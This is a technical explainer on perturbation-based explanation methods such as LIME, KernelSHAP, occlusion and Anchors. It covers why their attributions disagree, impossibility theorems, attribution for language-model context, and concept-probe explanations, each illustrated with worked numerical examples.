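The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and make the altered inputs more realistic. For images, LIME-G uses a generative network called DeepFill to fill each gap with content that matches its surroundings. In the test with 200 images, the classifier's predictions for LIME-G's altered copies were spread almost evenly across the classes, instead of concentrating in the jigsaw puzzle class.

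Lindl and colleagues built a newer version, LILI, around a stronger infilling network called LaMa, and compared it with ordinary LIME and LIME-G on ImageNet photographs. The realism score in the table compares the activations that real and altered images produce in a classifier, and lower is better. To compute the quality score, they take the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted regions, enlarge it and run the classifier on it. Small rectangles that the classifier still recognises get low scores, which are better. Stability is the agreement between ten explanations of the same image, where 1 is perfect.

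| Method | Realism score | Average quality score | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, average colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 | 0.72 | about 9 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 | 0.85 | about 12 |

Infilling does not always make the perturbed copies more realistic. Copies infilled by DeepFill were further from real images than copies with flat patches of colour, while LILI's were much closer. However, LILI's advantage in explanation quality is small, because scores varied far more between individual images than the average scores did between the three methods.

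A good realism score also doesn't show that the infiller removed anything. An infiller that put every missing object back as it was would get a perfect score. In one example, LaMa reconstructed three rose hips from slivers of red left at the edges of the mask. When the researchers widened the mask by eight pixels, LaMa painted background instead and the classifier's confidence dropped. With the original mask, LIME would have given the rose hips little weight.

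With an infiller, the surrogate imitates the classifier and the infiller together. It approximates f(I(x, z)), where f is the classifier, I is the infiller, x is the input and z is the mask. For the label "zebra", if the head is visible, a good infiller may paint stripes over the missing flanks, and the flanks then get a weight near zero even if the classifier relies on them. A different infiller could produce a different explanation of the same classifier. The infiller LaMa learned from photographs of places and of celebrities' faces, so there is little reason to expect it to fill in a lung realistically.

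Infilling also makes the components depend on one another. LIME always replaces a given superpixel with the same colour, but LaMa's infill depends on which other superpixels are missing. Lindl and colleagues suggest this as one reason for LILI's lower stability.

For text, *LIME-LLM* has a language model write fluent alternatives instead of deleting words. This avoids fragments like "movie bad", but the weight of "bad" then depends on what the language model writes in its place. Replacing "bad" with "long" tests a sentiment classifier very differently from replacing it with "superb".

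### Credit for a column the model ignores

With tabular data, an analyst can avoid impossible applicants by drawing the missing values from real applicants who resemble the original in the remaining columns. If LIME keeps an applicant's 30 years of work and redraws the age, it draws mostly from older people. The copies are all plausible, but the surrogate may give weight to a column that the model never uses.

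*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates this with a simple model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Let x₁ be 1 for applicants over 40 and 0 for the rest, and let x₂ be 1 for those with long employment and 0 for the rest. Suppose half of all applicants are over 40, half have long employment, and x₁ and x₂ match for 90 per cent. We want to explain the score of an applicant over 40 with long employment.

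| Columns kept | Average score, independent draws | Average score, realistic draws |
|---|---|---|
| Age and employment | 1 | 1 |
| Age only | 1 | 1 |
| Employment only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With independent draws and all four masks counting equally, age gets a weight of 0.5 and employment correctly gets zero. With realistic draws, age gets 0.3 and employment gets 0.2. Employment gets a nonzero weight because it helps predict age. If the two columns always matched, each would get 0.25, even though the model uses only age. *DLIME* fits its surrogate to real data points and has a related problem. If age and employment always rise together in those points, no regression on them can determine which one the model uses.

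Researchers disagree about which kind of draw is better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent draws for almost all purposes, because realistic ones confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer realistic draws for risk management, because independent draws test the model where real data never occurs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults with both kinds and notes that realistic draws need a further model of how the columns are related.

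The case for independent draws is stronger when the aim is a faithful explanation of the model, because a weight of 0.2 for an unused column is wrong about what the model relies on. The explanation is still only as good as the model's outputs for improbable people. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the decision, and independent draws served that purpose better in the paper's experiments. A biologist may care more about which genes matter than about the model, and realistic draws identified more of the relevant genes when the model used only a few.

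An auditor looking for discrimination may have a use for both realistic and independent draws. If a lender's model ignores race but uses postcodes that closely track it, realistic draws would give race some credit and so expose the proxy, while independent draws would give it none. Auditors also have to consider deliberate deception, because *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a model that looks harmless under explanations like LIME's.

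## What should one believe when perturbation methods disagree?

An engineer who doubts LIME's explanation of an x-ray can compare it with explanations from several other methods that also remove parts of an input and record how the model responds. Data scientists often run more than one of these methods on the same prediction. The methods frequently rank the components differently, and sometimes a component that counts for the prediction in one explanation counts against it in another. These conflicts can remain even when every method has all the queries it needs, as with the four scores for "not good".

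### Occlusion, Shapley values and Anchors

Occlusion removes one component at a time. The weight of component j is the output for the original input minus the output without that component:

oⱼ = f(x) − f(x without j)

The model gives "not good" 0.1 and "good" alone 0.9, so occlusion gives "not" a weight of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The model gives "not" alone 0.3, so the weight of "good" is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Occlusion needs only one query per component and one for the original, with no random sampling or kernel width. It fails when components duplicate one another. If an x-ray has the hospital tag in two corners and either tag is enough to produce the diagnosis, hiding either one alone changes nothing, so both get a weight of zero.

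Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns together. When members join one at a time, each changes the group's earnings on arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible joining orders. In an explanation, the members are the components, and a group's earnings are the model's output when only that group's components are present.

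The words in "not good" can be added in two orders to an empty text, which scores 0.5. Adding "not" first lowers the score to 0.3, and adding "good" then lowers it to 0.1. Adding "good" first raises the score to 0.9, and adding "not" then lowers it to 0.1. Averaged over both orders, the credit is (−0.2 − 0.8)/2 = −0.5 for "not" and (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = +0.1 for "good".

For n components, the formula is

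φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of components that leaves out j, and v(S) is the output when only the components in S are present. The factorials give the fraction of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. Shapley values always add up to the output for the full input minus the output with all components removed, here 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

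The exact calculation needs 2ⁿ outputs, or about a million for 20 components. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values from a sample of masks with a weighted regression like LIME's. Its weights are

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where k is the number of components that the mask z keeps and C(n, k) is the number of masks that keep k components. With ten components, a mask that keeps nine has a weight of 0.1, a mask that keeps five has 0.0014, and a mask that keeps one has 0.1 again. A nearly empty copy therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME all but ignores it.

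The formula divides by zero when k is 0 or n. KernelSHAP treats those two weights as infinite, so its surrogate has to match the model exactly on the empty input and on the complete one. For "not good", this fixes the intercept at 0.5 and makes the two word weights add up to −0.4. The one-word texts then count equally, and the regression has to minimise

(−0.2 − w(not))² + (0.4 − w(good))²

Under the constraint, the minimum is at −0.5 for "not" and +0.1 for "good", which are the Shapley values. LIME gives the same word weights when all four texts count equally, but the match is a coincidence of having only two components.

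Anchors, a 2018 method from LIME's creators, returns a rule instead of weights. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule's precision as the probability that an input satisfying it gets the same label as the original, and its coverage as the probability that a random input satisfies it. Suppose a score below 0.5 means "negative". Both texts that contain "not" are negative, so the rule "contains 'not'" has a precision of 1 and covers half of the four texts. The rule "contains 'good'" has a precision of 0.5.

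| Method | "not" | "good" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.8 | −0.2 | How does this word's presence change the score if the other word stays? |
| Shapley values | −0.5 | +0.1 | How should the words share the change from the empty text's score? |
| Anchors | enough | not enough | Which words keep the prediction negative whatever else is missing? |

Occlusion and Shapley values give "good" opposite signs in the phrase "not good", and both are correct. The occlusion weight is negative because deleting "good" from the phrase raises the score. Averaged over the two orders in which the words can be added, however, adding "good" raises the score, so its Shapley value is positive. A writer who wants to raise the score by deleting a word needs the occlusion weights, because the Shapley value would mislead her about the effect of deleting "good".

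The methods can differ even more when there are more components. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a shape detector that returns 1 only when all four superpixels are visible. A contrasting example is a model that returns 1 when at least one of four tags is visible. By symmetry, the four components of each model have equal weights.

| Method | Weight if the model needs all four | Weight if any one is enough |
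|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME, all copies equal | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Hiding one component changes the first model's output from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the second's, yet Shapley values and LIME give both models the same explanation. Occlusion distinguishes them, but an engineer who saw its scores of zero for the second model might conclude that the model ignores the tags.

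### How often explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods to understand a prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead for differences in the top features, their order, and their signs.

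The researchers turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For methods that needed a sample size, they chose one large enough that increasing it made little difference, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

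The comparison on news texts used the top 11 words, a quarter of the 44 in an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random orderings of 44 words would have an average agreement of about 0.02, so most pairs were closer to chance than to full agreement.

The agreement figures for tabular data need more careful interpretation. One dataset described criminal defendants with seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random lists of five from seven features share 71 per cent of their entries on average, so feature agreement can be high even when the methods' rankings are unrelated. Rank correlation over all seven features is more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, it was negative for multiple defendants, which means that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other.

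LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 95 per cent of their top features in common. Both masked the same regions, taken from a map of the objects in each image. These maps may contain only a few regions, which would make agreement easier. Gradient methods that scored single pixels hardly agreed, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

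On tabular data, explanation methods disagreed as much or more for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may produce different false explanations. Interactions between features could also cause disagreement, even if no explanation is false. If "not" and "good" did not interact, the weights from LIME, occlusion and Shapley values would match.

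In a further study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for the defendants. The pairs were selected to vary in how much they agreed, so the ratings do not measure how common disagreement is. When participants saw a conflict that included KernelSHAP, they chose it 66.7 per cent of the time. The figure for Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, was 7.0 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third which explanation better matched their intuition.

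An explanation that matches intuition is plausible, but the match can't test whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Of the 14 study participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to settle them, and two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. The first two groups, 12 of the 14 people, are the source of the often-quoted figure that 86 per cent of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do.

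*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree, with a setting that controls how much agreement matters. If the training removes interactions, the methods will agree for a good reason. But agreement is not evidence that an explanation answers the user's question. For "not good", LIME with equal weights and KernelSHAP both give "good" +0.1. A majority vote would reject occlusion's answer, even though occlusion is the only one of the three with the right sign for deleting the word.

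### One regression over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer a reason for the conflicts in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that seven other popular methods, including KernelSHAP, occlusion and several gradient methods, fit a simple surrogate over perturbations of the input, as LIME does. The methods differ only in their neighbourhoods and how they measure the surrogate's error. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all use masks and squared error but weight the masks differently. Most of the gradient methods add noise to the input or scale it, and fit the surrogate to the model's gradients instead of its outputs.

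We can see the effect by turning each set of weights for "not good" into a surrogate and using it to predict all four scores. For occlusion, we choose the intercept so that the surrogate matches the model on the full text.

| Text | Model | LIME, equal weights | KernelSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
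| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

LIME's error is the same size for all four texts. KernelSHAP is exact for the full and empty texts but off by 0.3 for each single word. Occlusion is exact for every text it queried, but it predicts an impossible 1.1 for the empty text, which it did not query.

The methods also differ in how much of the −0.6 interaction between the words they assign to each word. Occlusion adds all of it to each word's separate effect (−0.2 for "not" and +0.4 for "good"), giving −0.8 and −0.2. Shapley values add half of it to each, giving −0.5 and +0.1. The share LIME adds depends on the kernel width. It is half when all texts have equal weight and approaches the whole as the kernel narrows.

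Han and colleagues prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of a given kind can achieve over all inputs. If a surrogate of that kind is accurate over one neighbourhood, its largest error over some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the four texts, d is 0.15 when error is measured as the absolute difference in score, so every weighted sum is off by at least that much on at least one of them. The theorem is not deep, since a weighted sum has to be wrong somewhere if the model isn't itself a weighted sum, but it implies that nobody can say which explanation is best before choosing a neighbourhood.

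The choice of perturbation also determines which methods score best in an evaluation. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should leave the prediction almost unchanged. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion were among the best methods. When they added a little random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. A test that blacks out patches of an image therefore favours methods that also black out patches, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a method is better for other purposes.

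Han and colleagues recommend a sanity check for choosing among methods: if the model is itself a weighted sum, the explanation should recover its weights. On continuous data, the versions of LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion that they analyse, which remove a feature by setting it to zero, fail this check. If the model multiplies a feature by 2 and the feature's value is 3, these methods return 6 rather than the weight, 2. They therefore recommend methods that add noise, such as SmoothGrad, for continuous data and mask-based methods for binary data.

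This advice assumes a particular question. The right answer is 6 for someone asking what happens when the feature goes from 3 to zero, and 2 for someone asking about the effect of raising it by one. Their other advice, to hold back some of the perturbed copies and measure fidelity on those, applies whatever the question is. They note that LIME's implementations fit the surrogate without testing it on separate perturbations, so it can overfit a small sample.

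### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Shapley values are considered rigorous because they satisfy axioms. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these axioms make a method unreliable for questions that people often use it to answer, such as whether a loan applicant's score would rise or fall if her income rose slightly.

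Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline. A baseline is a set of comparison inputs, such as the training data.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
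- The feature is continuous around the input, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the small interval that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour that the user wants to test inside the interval, it contains the models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

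Under these conditions, suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income". Specificity is the user's chance of being right about the least favourable model of one kind, and sensitivity is the chance for the other kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for each, and no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off.

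The proof relies on being able to change a model's outputs away from the input. Suppose a model uses only income, scores an applicant at 0.6 and averages 0.4 over the baseline. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be 0.2. But the score could be rising or falling at the applicant's income, because the model's outputs for other incomes can always be adjusted to keep the average at 0.4. Linearity extends the argument to models with several features.

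The theorem covers Shapley values and Integrated Gradients but not LIME or occlusion, which are not complete. For the detector that needs all four superpixels, the output changes by 1, but LIME's weights add up to 0.5 and occlusion's add up to 4. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to words that are either present or absent, even with KernelSHAP, because it assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

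LIME's exemption is a weak reason to prefer it. When all copies were equal, LIME gave the same weights to the model that needs all four components and the model that needs only one, so it too can fail to show whether removing a component matters.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem extends beyond the theorem's worst-case models, which training may never produce. First, they analyse a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 contradicts the slope of the curve between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close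 to chance in almost every test.

LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but no method did so on images. We can learn little from these results about LIME as people normally use it, because the version in the experiments added random noise to the features instead of masking them, and on images it scored single pixels instead of superpixels.

The theorem affects published research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated benefit of a treatment. Even a value of zero does not imply this, because opposite effects can cancel out.

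Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by how much it narrows down the possible models. They compare the models that share the original prediction with those that share both the prediction and the explanation. The explanation is informative only if the second set is less complex, meaning that its models are less able to fit random labels. An explanation that just repeats the model's score fails this test, although it is perfectly accurate.

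By this standard, Shapley values and Anchors are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function with a given slope at one point can do almost anything elsewhere. Günther and colleagues class LIME as an approximate gradient, but that description fits a version with a very narrow neighbourhood better than the usual one, which hides half of an image. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust a model is, or state the region over which an explanation holds.

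### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model about it. Suppose the task is to find out whether the output changes by at least ε when one feature increases by up to δ. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, a change of that size can't hide in an arbitrarily narrow spike, so random queries will eventually find it. They give a test that never raises a false alarm and detects the change with probability

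1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

after n queries. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92 per cent chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90 per cent.

Testing the effect of removing a whole component takes far fewer queries. An engineer can check whether the diagnosis for one x-ray depends on the hospital tag by comparing the outputs with and without it, which takes two queries. If there are two tags, four queries cover every combination and show whether either tag is enough on its own. The results still depend on what replaces the tag.

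A surrogate is more useful when there are too many possible changes to test directly. An engineer with 100 superpixels and no guess about which ones affect the output can't try every combination, but LIME or KernelSHAP can suggest a few regions to test. If the methods disagree about a region, the engineer should first decide which change to the image matters, then make it and check the model's new output.

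### Language models and combinations of sentences

Researchers now apply the same method to generated text. When a language model answers from documents that a user supplies, the user may want to know which sentences the answer came from. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) deletes random sets of sentences and records the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. It then fits a weighted sum over the sentences to log(p/(1 − p)), using the Lasso to keep only a few of them.

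The logarithm avoids impossible predictions like occlusion's 1.1 because each of its values corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so a few dozen queries can be enough even for a long document. In the researchers' tests, deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more than deleting those chosen by attention weights or by similarity to the answer.

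Another group of methods measures how much the output changes. gSMILE alters the words of a prompt, measures the distance between the new and original responses, and fits a weighted sum to those distances. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) describes Image Editing SMILE, which does this for the words of an instruction to an image editor. A distance has no direction, so a large weight shows that a word mattered but not whether it made a particular answer more likely.

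All these surrogates are weighted sums, so they have trouble with answers that combine several sentences. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One sentence names the director and another gives her birthplace. The model needs both, but a weighted sum can't distinguish this from a document that states the answer twice. A surrogate with interactions can, because it adds terms for combinations:

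g(z) = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

A document of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples of sentences, far too many interactions to estimate one by one. SPEX, a 2025 method from Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few of these combinations matter. It chooses its masks in a pattern that lets an algorithm from error-correcting codes identify those combinations, and it can handle about 1,000 components. On long inputs, it reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20 per cent better than methods without interactions, but it needed tens of thousands of queries.

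ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues published later in 2025, reduces the computation needed by about a factor of ten. They observed that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they add one component at a time. ProxySPEX fits many small trees to the outputs for masked inputs, then extracts the important interactions from the trees. Mollapour and colleagues also use boosted trees, but to approximate concept scores.

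Estimating the interactions removes one cause of disagreement between methods. The formula for "not good" that includes the interaction reproduces all four scores and is enough to calculate the occlusion weights, the Shapley values and LIME's weights at any kernel width. For a long document, the formula is only an estimate, and it describes how the model responds to text with sentences missing. Deleting the birthplace sentence and asking the question again is still the way to test whether the answer depends on it.

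## How can the same method explain a concept inside the model?

Ribeiro and colleagues make no assumptions about the function f that LIME explains. For each altered copy of the input, their algorithm stores only the mask, the value of f and the copy's weight. An engineer can therefore replace f with any other number that the network computes from the input. If that number is the strength of the concept "striped" instead of the probability of "zebra", the same regression shows which parts of a photograph raised the stripe score.

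### Replacing the output with a concept score

Let h(x) be the activations of one layer and e a probe for a concept on that layer. The concept score

c(x) = e(h(x))

takes an input and returns a number, just as f does, so it can replace f in LIME's objective:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(c, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The surrogate g now imitates the concept score. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a concept and a layer, train the probe e on the layer's activations, and keep the network and the probe fixed from then on.
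2. Divide the input x into interpretable components, such as superpixels.
3. Draw a random mask z and make the copy x_z.
4. Run the network on x_z as far as the chosen layer, apply the probe, and record c(x_z) together with the mask and the weight πₓ(z).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are N copies.
6. Fit a weighted sum of at most K components to the recorded scores and return its weights.

Only steps 1 and 4 differ from LIME for outputs. A positive weight now means that the concept score tends to be higher when the superpixel is visible. The explanation is still sensitive to the random masks, the kernel width and the filler. The filler may be a particular problem for concepts that describe patterns, because a grey patch with sharp edges could raise the score for "striped" or "checked".

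Explaining many concepts takes little more computation than explaining one. Running the network is the slow part, and one pass over an altered copy produces the activations for every probe on the layer, plus the output if the pass continues to the end. After running a bird bottleneck model on 1,000 altered copies of a photograph, an engineer could explain the species and all 112 attributes without running the network again.

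A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, b + v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + …, so Mardaoui and Garreau's result about sums of functions applies to it. If the surrogate keeps every component, a superpixel's weight for the concept is the same weighted sum of its weights for the individual neurons. Suppose the sky has a LIME weight of 2 for a neuron that the probe multiplies by 0.5, and a weight of 1 for a neuron that it multiplies by −1. The two effects cancel, so the sky gets a weight of zero for the concept even though it affects both neurons.

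Mollapour and colleagues make this replacement in ConceptSMILE, a method for auditing concept scores that they test on retinal photographs. They hide random superpixels, record how far the score for "lesion", "blood vessels" or "optic disc" falls, and fit a separate surrogate for each concept. Their kernel has the same exponential form as LIME's, but it uses the distance between embeddings of the original image and the altered copy instead of the distance between masks. Two copies that each hide one superpixel can therefore get different weights, depending on what the hidden superpixel contained.

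Their surrogate predicts the fall in the score, c(x) − c(x_z). A weighted sum fitted to this fall would have the usual weights with the signs reversed. They fit boosted decision trees instead, which don't provide one weight per region.

### Access, layers and probes

With this replacement, LIME is no longer fully model-agnostic, because computing c(x) requires the network's activations. Companies that sell access to a model often don't provide them. The activations aren't needed for a concept bottleneck model that reports its concept scores.

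ConceptSMILE avoids the problem by taking its scores from other models. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, answers questions about the retinal photograph. This requires no hidden activations, but the explanation describes only how MedSAM or Qwen2.5-VL judges "lesion". A hospital that diagnoses with a different network would learn nothing from it about the concepts inside that network.

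The engineer also has to choose a layer. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained probes for two concepts at several depths of an image classifier. Probes for "snake" became more accurate with depth, and a very early layer did not seem to contain the concept at all. The other concept was a visual pattern with fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as fur against a plain wall. Probes for it were most accurate in the middle of the network.

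LIME would produce a map at any of these layers, even those where the probe fails, because a probe that can't recognise snakes still returns a number for every altered copy, and LIME can still fit a regression to those numbers. The probe's accuracy on new examples is therefore worth checking before looking at a map.

Two accurate probes for the same concept can lead to different explanations. Konz and colleagues compared ordinary probes with sparse ones, which may use only a few neurons. For snakes, the training images that most influenced a sparse probe's predictions differed from those that most influenced an ordinary probe's. Almost all the images at either extreme of influence on the sparse probes had a honeycomb-like texture similar to snake scales. *Concept backpropagation* (2023) also warns that a probe need not use the same information as the layer itself, so a LIME map for "striped"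 is strictly a map for one probe on one layer.

*Concept backpropagation* makes the same replacement but doesn't use masks. It follows the gradients of the probe's output to find a change to the input that maximizes that output. The result shows what the probe responds to, which may include things that are absent from the original image, whereas LIME can only weight parts that are already there.

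### Logits, probabilities and yes-or-no scores

A probe usually computes a raw score, called a logit, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The logit can be any number, but the probability flattens out near 0 and 1. When the logit falls from 6 to 3, for example, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953.

Suppose a photograph contains a zebra's flanks and a slatted fence, and either one is strong evidence of stripes. The table gives the probe's response on three scales. The last is a yes-or-no score that is 1 if the logit is above zero.

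| Visible | Logit | Probability | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanks and fence | 6 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Flanks only | 3 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Fence only | 3 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

On the logit scale, the flanks and the fence each get a weight of 3 at any kernel width, and the surrogate fits perfectly. On the probability scale, hiding the fence lowers the score by 0.045 if the flanks are visible and by 0.453 if they are not. If all four copies count equally, each region's weight is the average of these two drops, 0.249. With a very narrow kernel, each weight is 0.045, and a reader might conclude that neither region matters much. On the yes-or-no scale, the weights are 0.5 with equal copies and fall to zero as the kernel narrows.

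Converting the logit to a probability has created an interaction between the regions and made the explanation depend on the kernel width. This problem will be common in practice, because people usually want to explain a concept that is clearly present, and the probability then changes little as the logit changes. ContextCite avoids the same problem for generated text by fitting its surrogate to a logit.

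The logit scale can mislead in the other direction. If a region raises the logit from −6 to −3, it gets a weight of 3, but the probability has only risen from 0.002 to 0.047 and the probe still classifies the image as having no stripes. The map for a photograph without stripes can therefore show weights as large as the map for a zebra, so a reader needs the score for the whole image alongside the weights.

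The choice of scale can also depend on how the network uses the score. Kůr and colleagues distinguish a probe's raw value from its activation, their term for the number between 0 and 1, and apply this distinction to the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues. One variant of these models passes probabilities to the rest of the network, while the others pass logits. In the variants that pass logits, the logit is the natural scale for explaining a concept, because a fall from 6 to 3 halves the number that the later layers receive. A probability or a yes-or-no score suits cases where the score is used to make a decision, such as when software sends an x-ray to a specialist if the probability of "bone spur" is above 0.5.

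Logits from different probes are not necessarily on the same scale. Doubling a probe's weights and constant doesn't move its decision boundary, but it doubles every weight in the explanation, and probes trained with different settings can differ in this way. A region with a weight of 3 for "striped" and 1 for "spotted" is therefore not necessarily three times as important to "striped" as to "spotted". Dividing each concept's score by its standard deviation over a set of ordinary photographs would make the weights more comparable.

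### A zebra in two regions

The difference between explaining a concept and explaining an output is easiest to see in a picture with two regions. Let S be 1 if the animal's body is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let B be the same for the background. Suppose the logits are

c = −1 + 3S + 0.5B for "striped"

f = c + 2B for "zebra"

Substituting the formula for c gives f = −1 + 3S + 2.5B. The four masks produce these values:

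| Visible | "Striped" score c | "Zebra" output f |
|---|---|---|
| Body and background | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Body only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Background only | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | −1.0 | −1.0 |

There is no interaction, so LIME recovers the formulas exactly:

| Explained function | Weight of the body | Weight of the background |
|---|---|---|
| "Striped" | 3 | 0.5 |
| "Zebra" | 3 | 2.5 |

The stripe score comes mostly from the animal. The background has 14 per cent of the total weight for "striped" but 45 per cent for "zebra", so much of the zebra output depends on something behind the animal, perhaps grassland. An engineer who saw only the map for "striped" might think that the classifier relied mainly on the animal. The map for "zebra" alone would show the reliance on the background but not whether the stripe score shared it.

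It is tempting to go further and reason that the network first detects stripes and then adds a bonus for grassland. The formula f = c + 2B does describe such a network, which we can call the stripe-reading model. But now take a direct model, whose later layers compute

f = −1 + 3S + 2.5B

from neurons that respond to the body and the background separately. One neuron in the same layer still holds the value c, perhaps because the output for "tiger" uses it, but the output for "zebra" never reads it.

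For every mask, the direct model has the same stripe score and the same zebra output as the stripe-reading model. LIME therefore returns the same two explanations for both. Taking more samples, changing the kernel width, or switching to occlusion or Shapley values would not help, because each would still use the same four rows, which are all the data these masks can provide. The two explanations can't show whether the output uses the concept. To find out, an engineer would have to change c inside the network and see whether f changes.

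A difference between the two maps is equally weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. Suppose a third network computes f = c − 0.5B, which equals −1 + 3S. The background gets a weight of 0.5 for "striped" and zero for "zebra", even though the body affects the zebra output only through c. The background also affects the output through c, but the −0.5B term cancels that effect.

### Concepts as the surrogate's inputs

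In the zebra example, the surrogate uses the regions as inputs to explain the concept. Much of the literature on "concept-based explanations" instead uses concepts as inputs to explain the model's output. The result might be that "striped" contributes 2.5 to "zebra" and "grassland" contributes 2, without showing which part of the photograph is responsible for the stripes.

ConLUX, a framework later renamed UnCLE, adapts existing local methods to use concepts. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) applies it to LIME, KernelSHAP, Anchors and LORE, which returns rules, including rules for what would change the prediction. For a photograph, Segment Anything outlines the objects, and each object counts as a concept. A mask lists the concepts to keep. The image generator Blended Latent Diffusion produces a picture that matches the mask, and the classifier's output for that picture goes into the regression.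 For text, a language model writes the altered versions.

ConLUX is model-agnostic because it needs only the classifier's output. Its concepts come from Segment Anything or a language model, not from the classifier's activations. A large weight for "grass" therefore shows that the output changes when the generator removes the grass, but not that any layer of the classifier represents grass.

*Beyond Attribution* uses a common test that removes the highest-ranked components and measures how much the model's confidence falls. With concepts as components, confidence fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points more for LIME and 15.1 points more for KernelSHAP than with the usual components. Some of the difference may come from removing more of the picture, because the test removes a given percentage of the components and an object is often larger than a superpixel.

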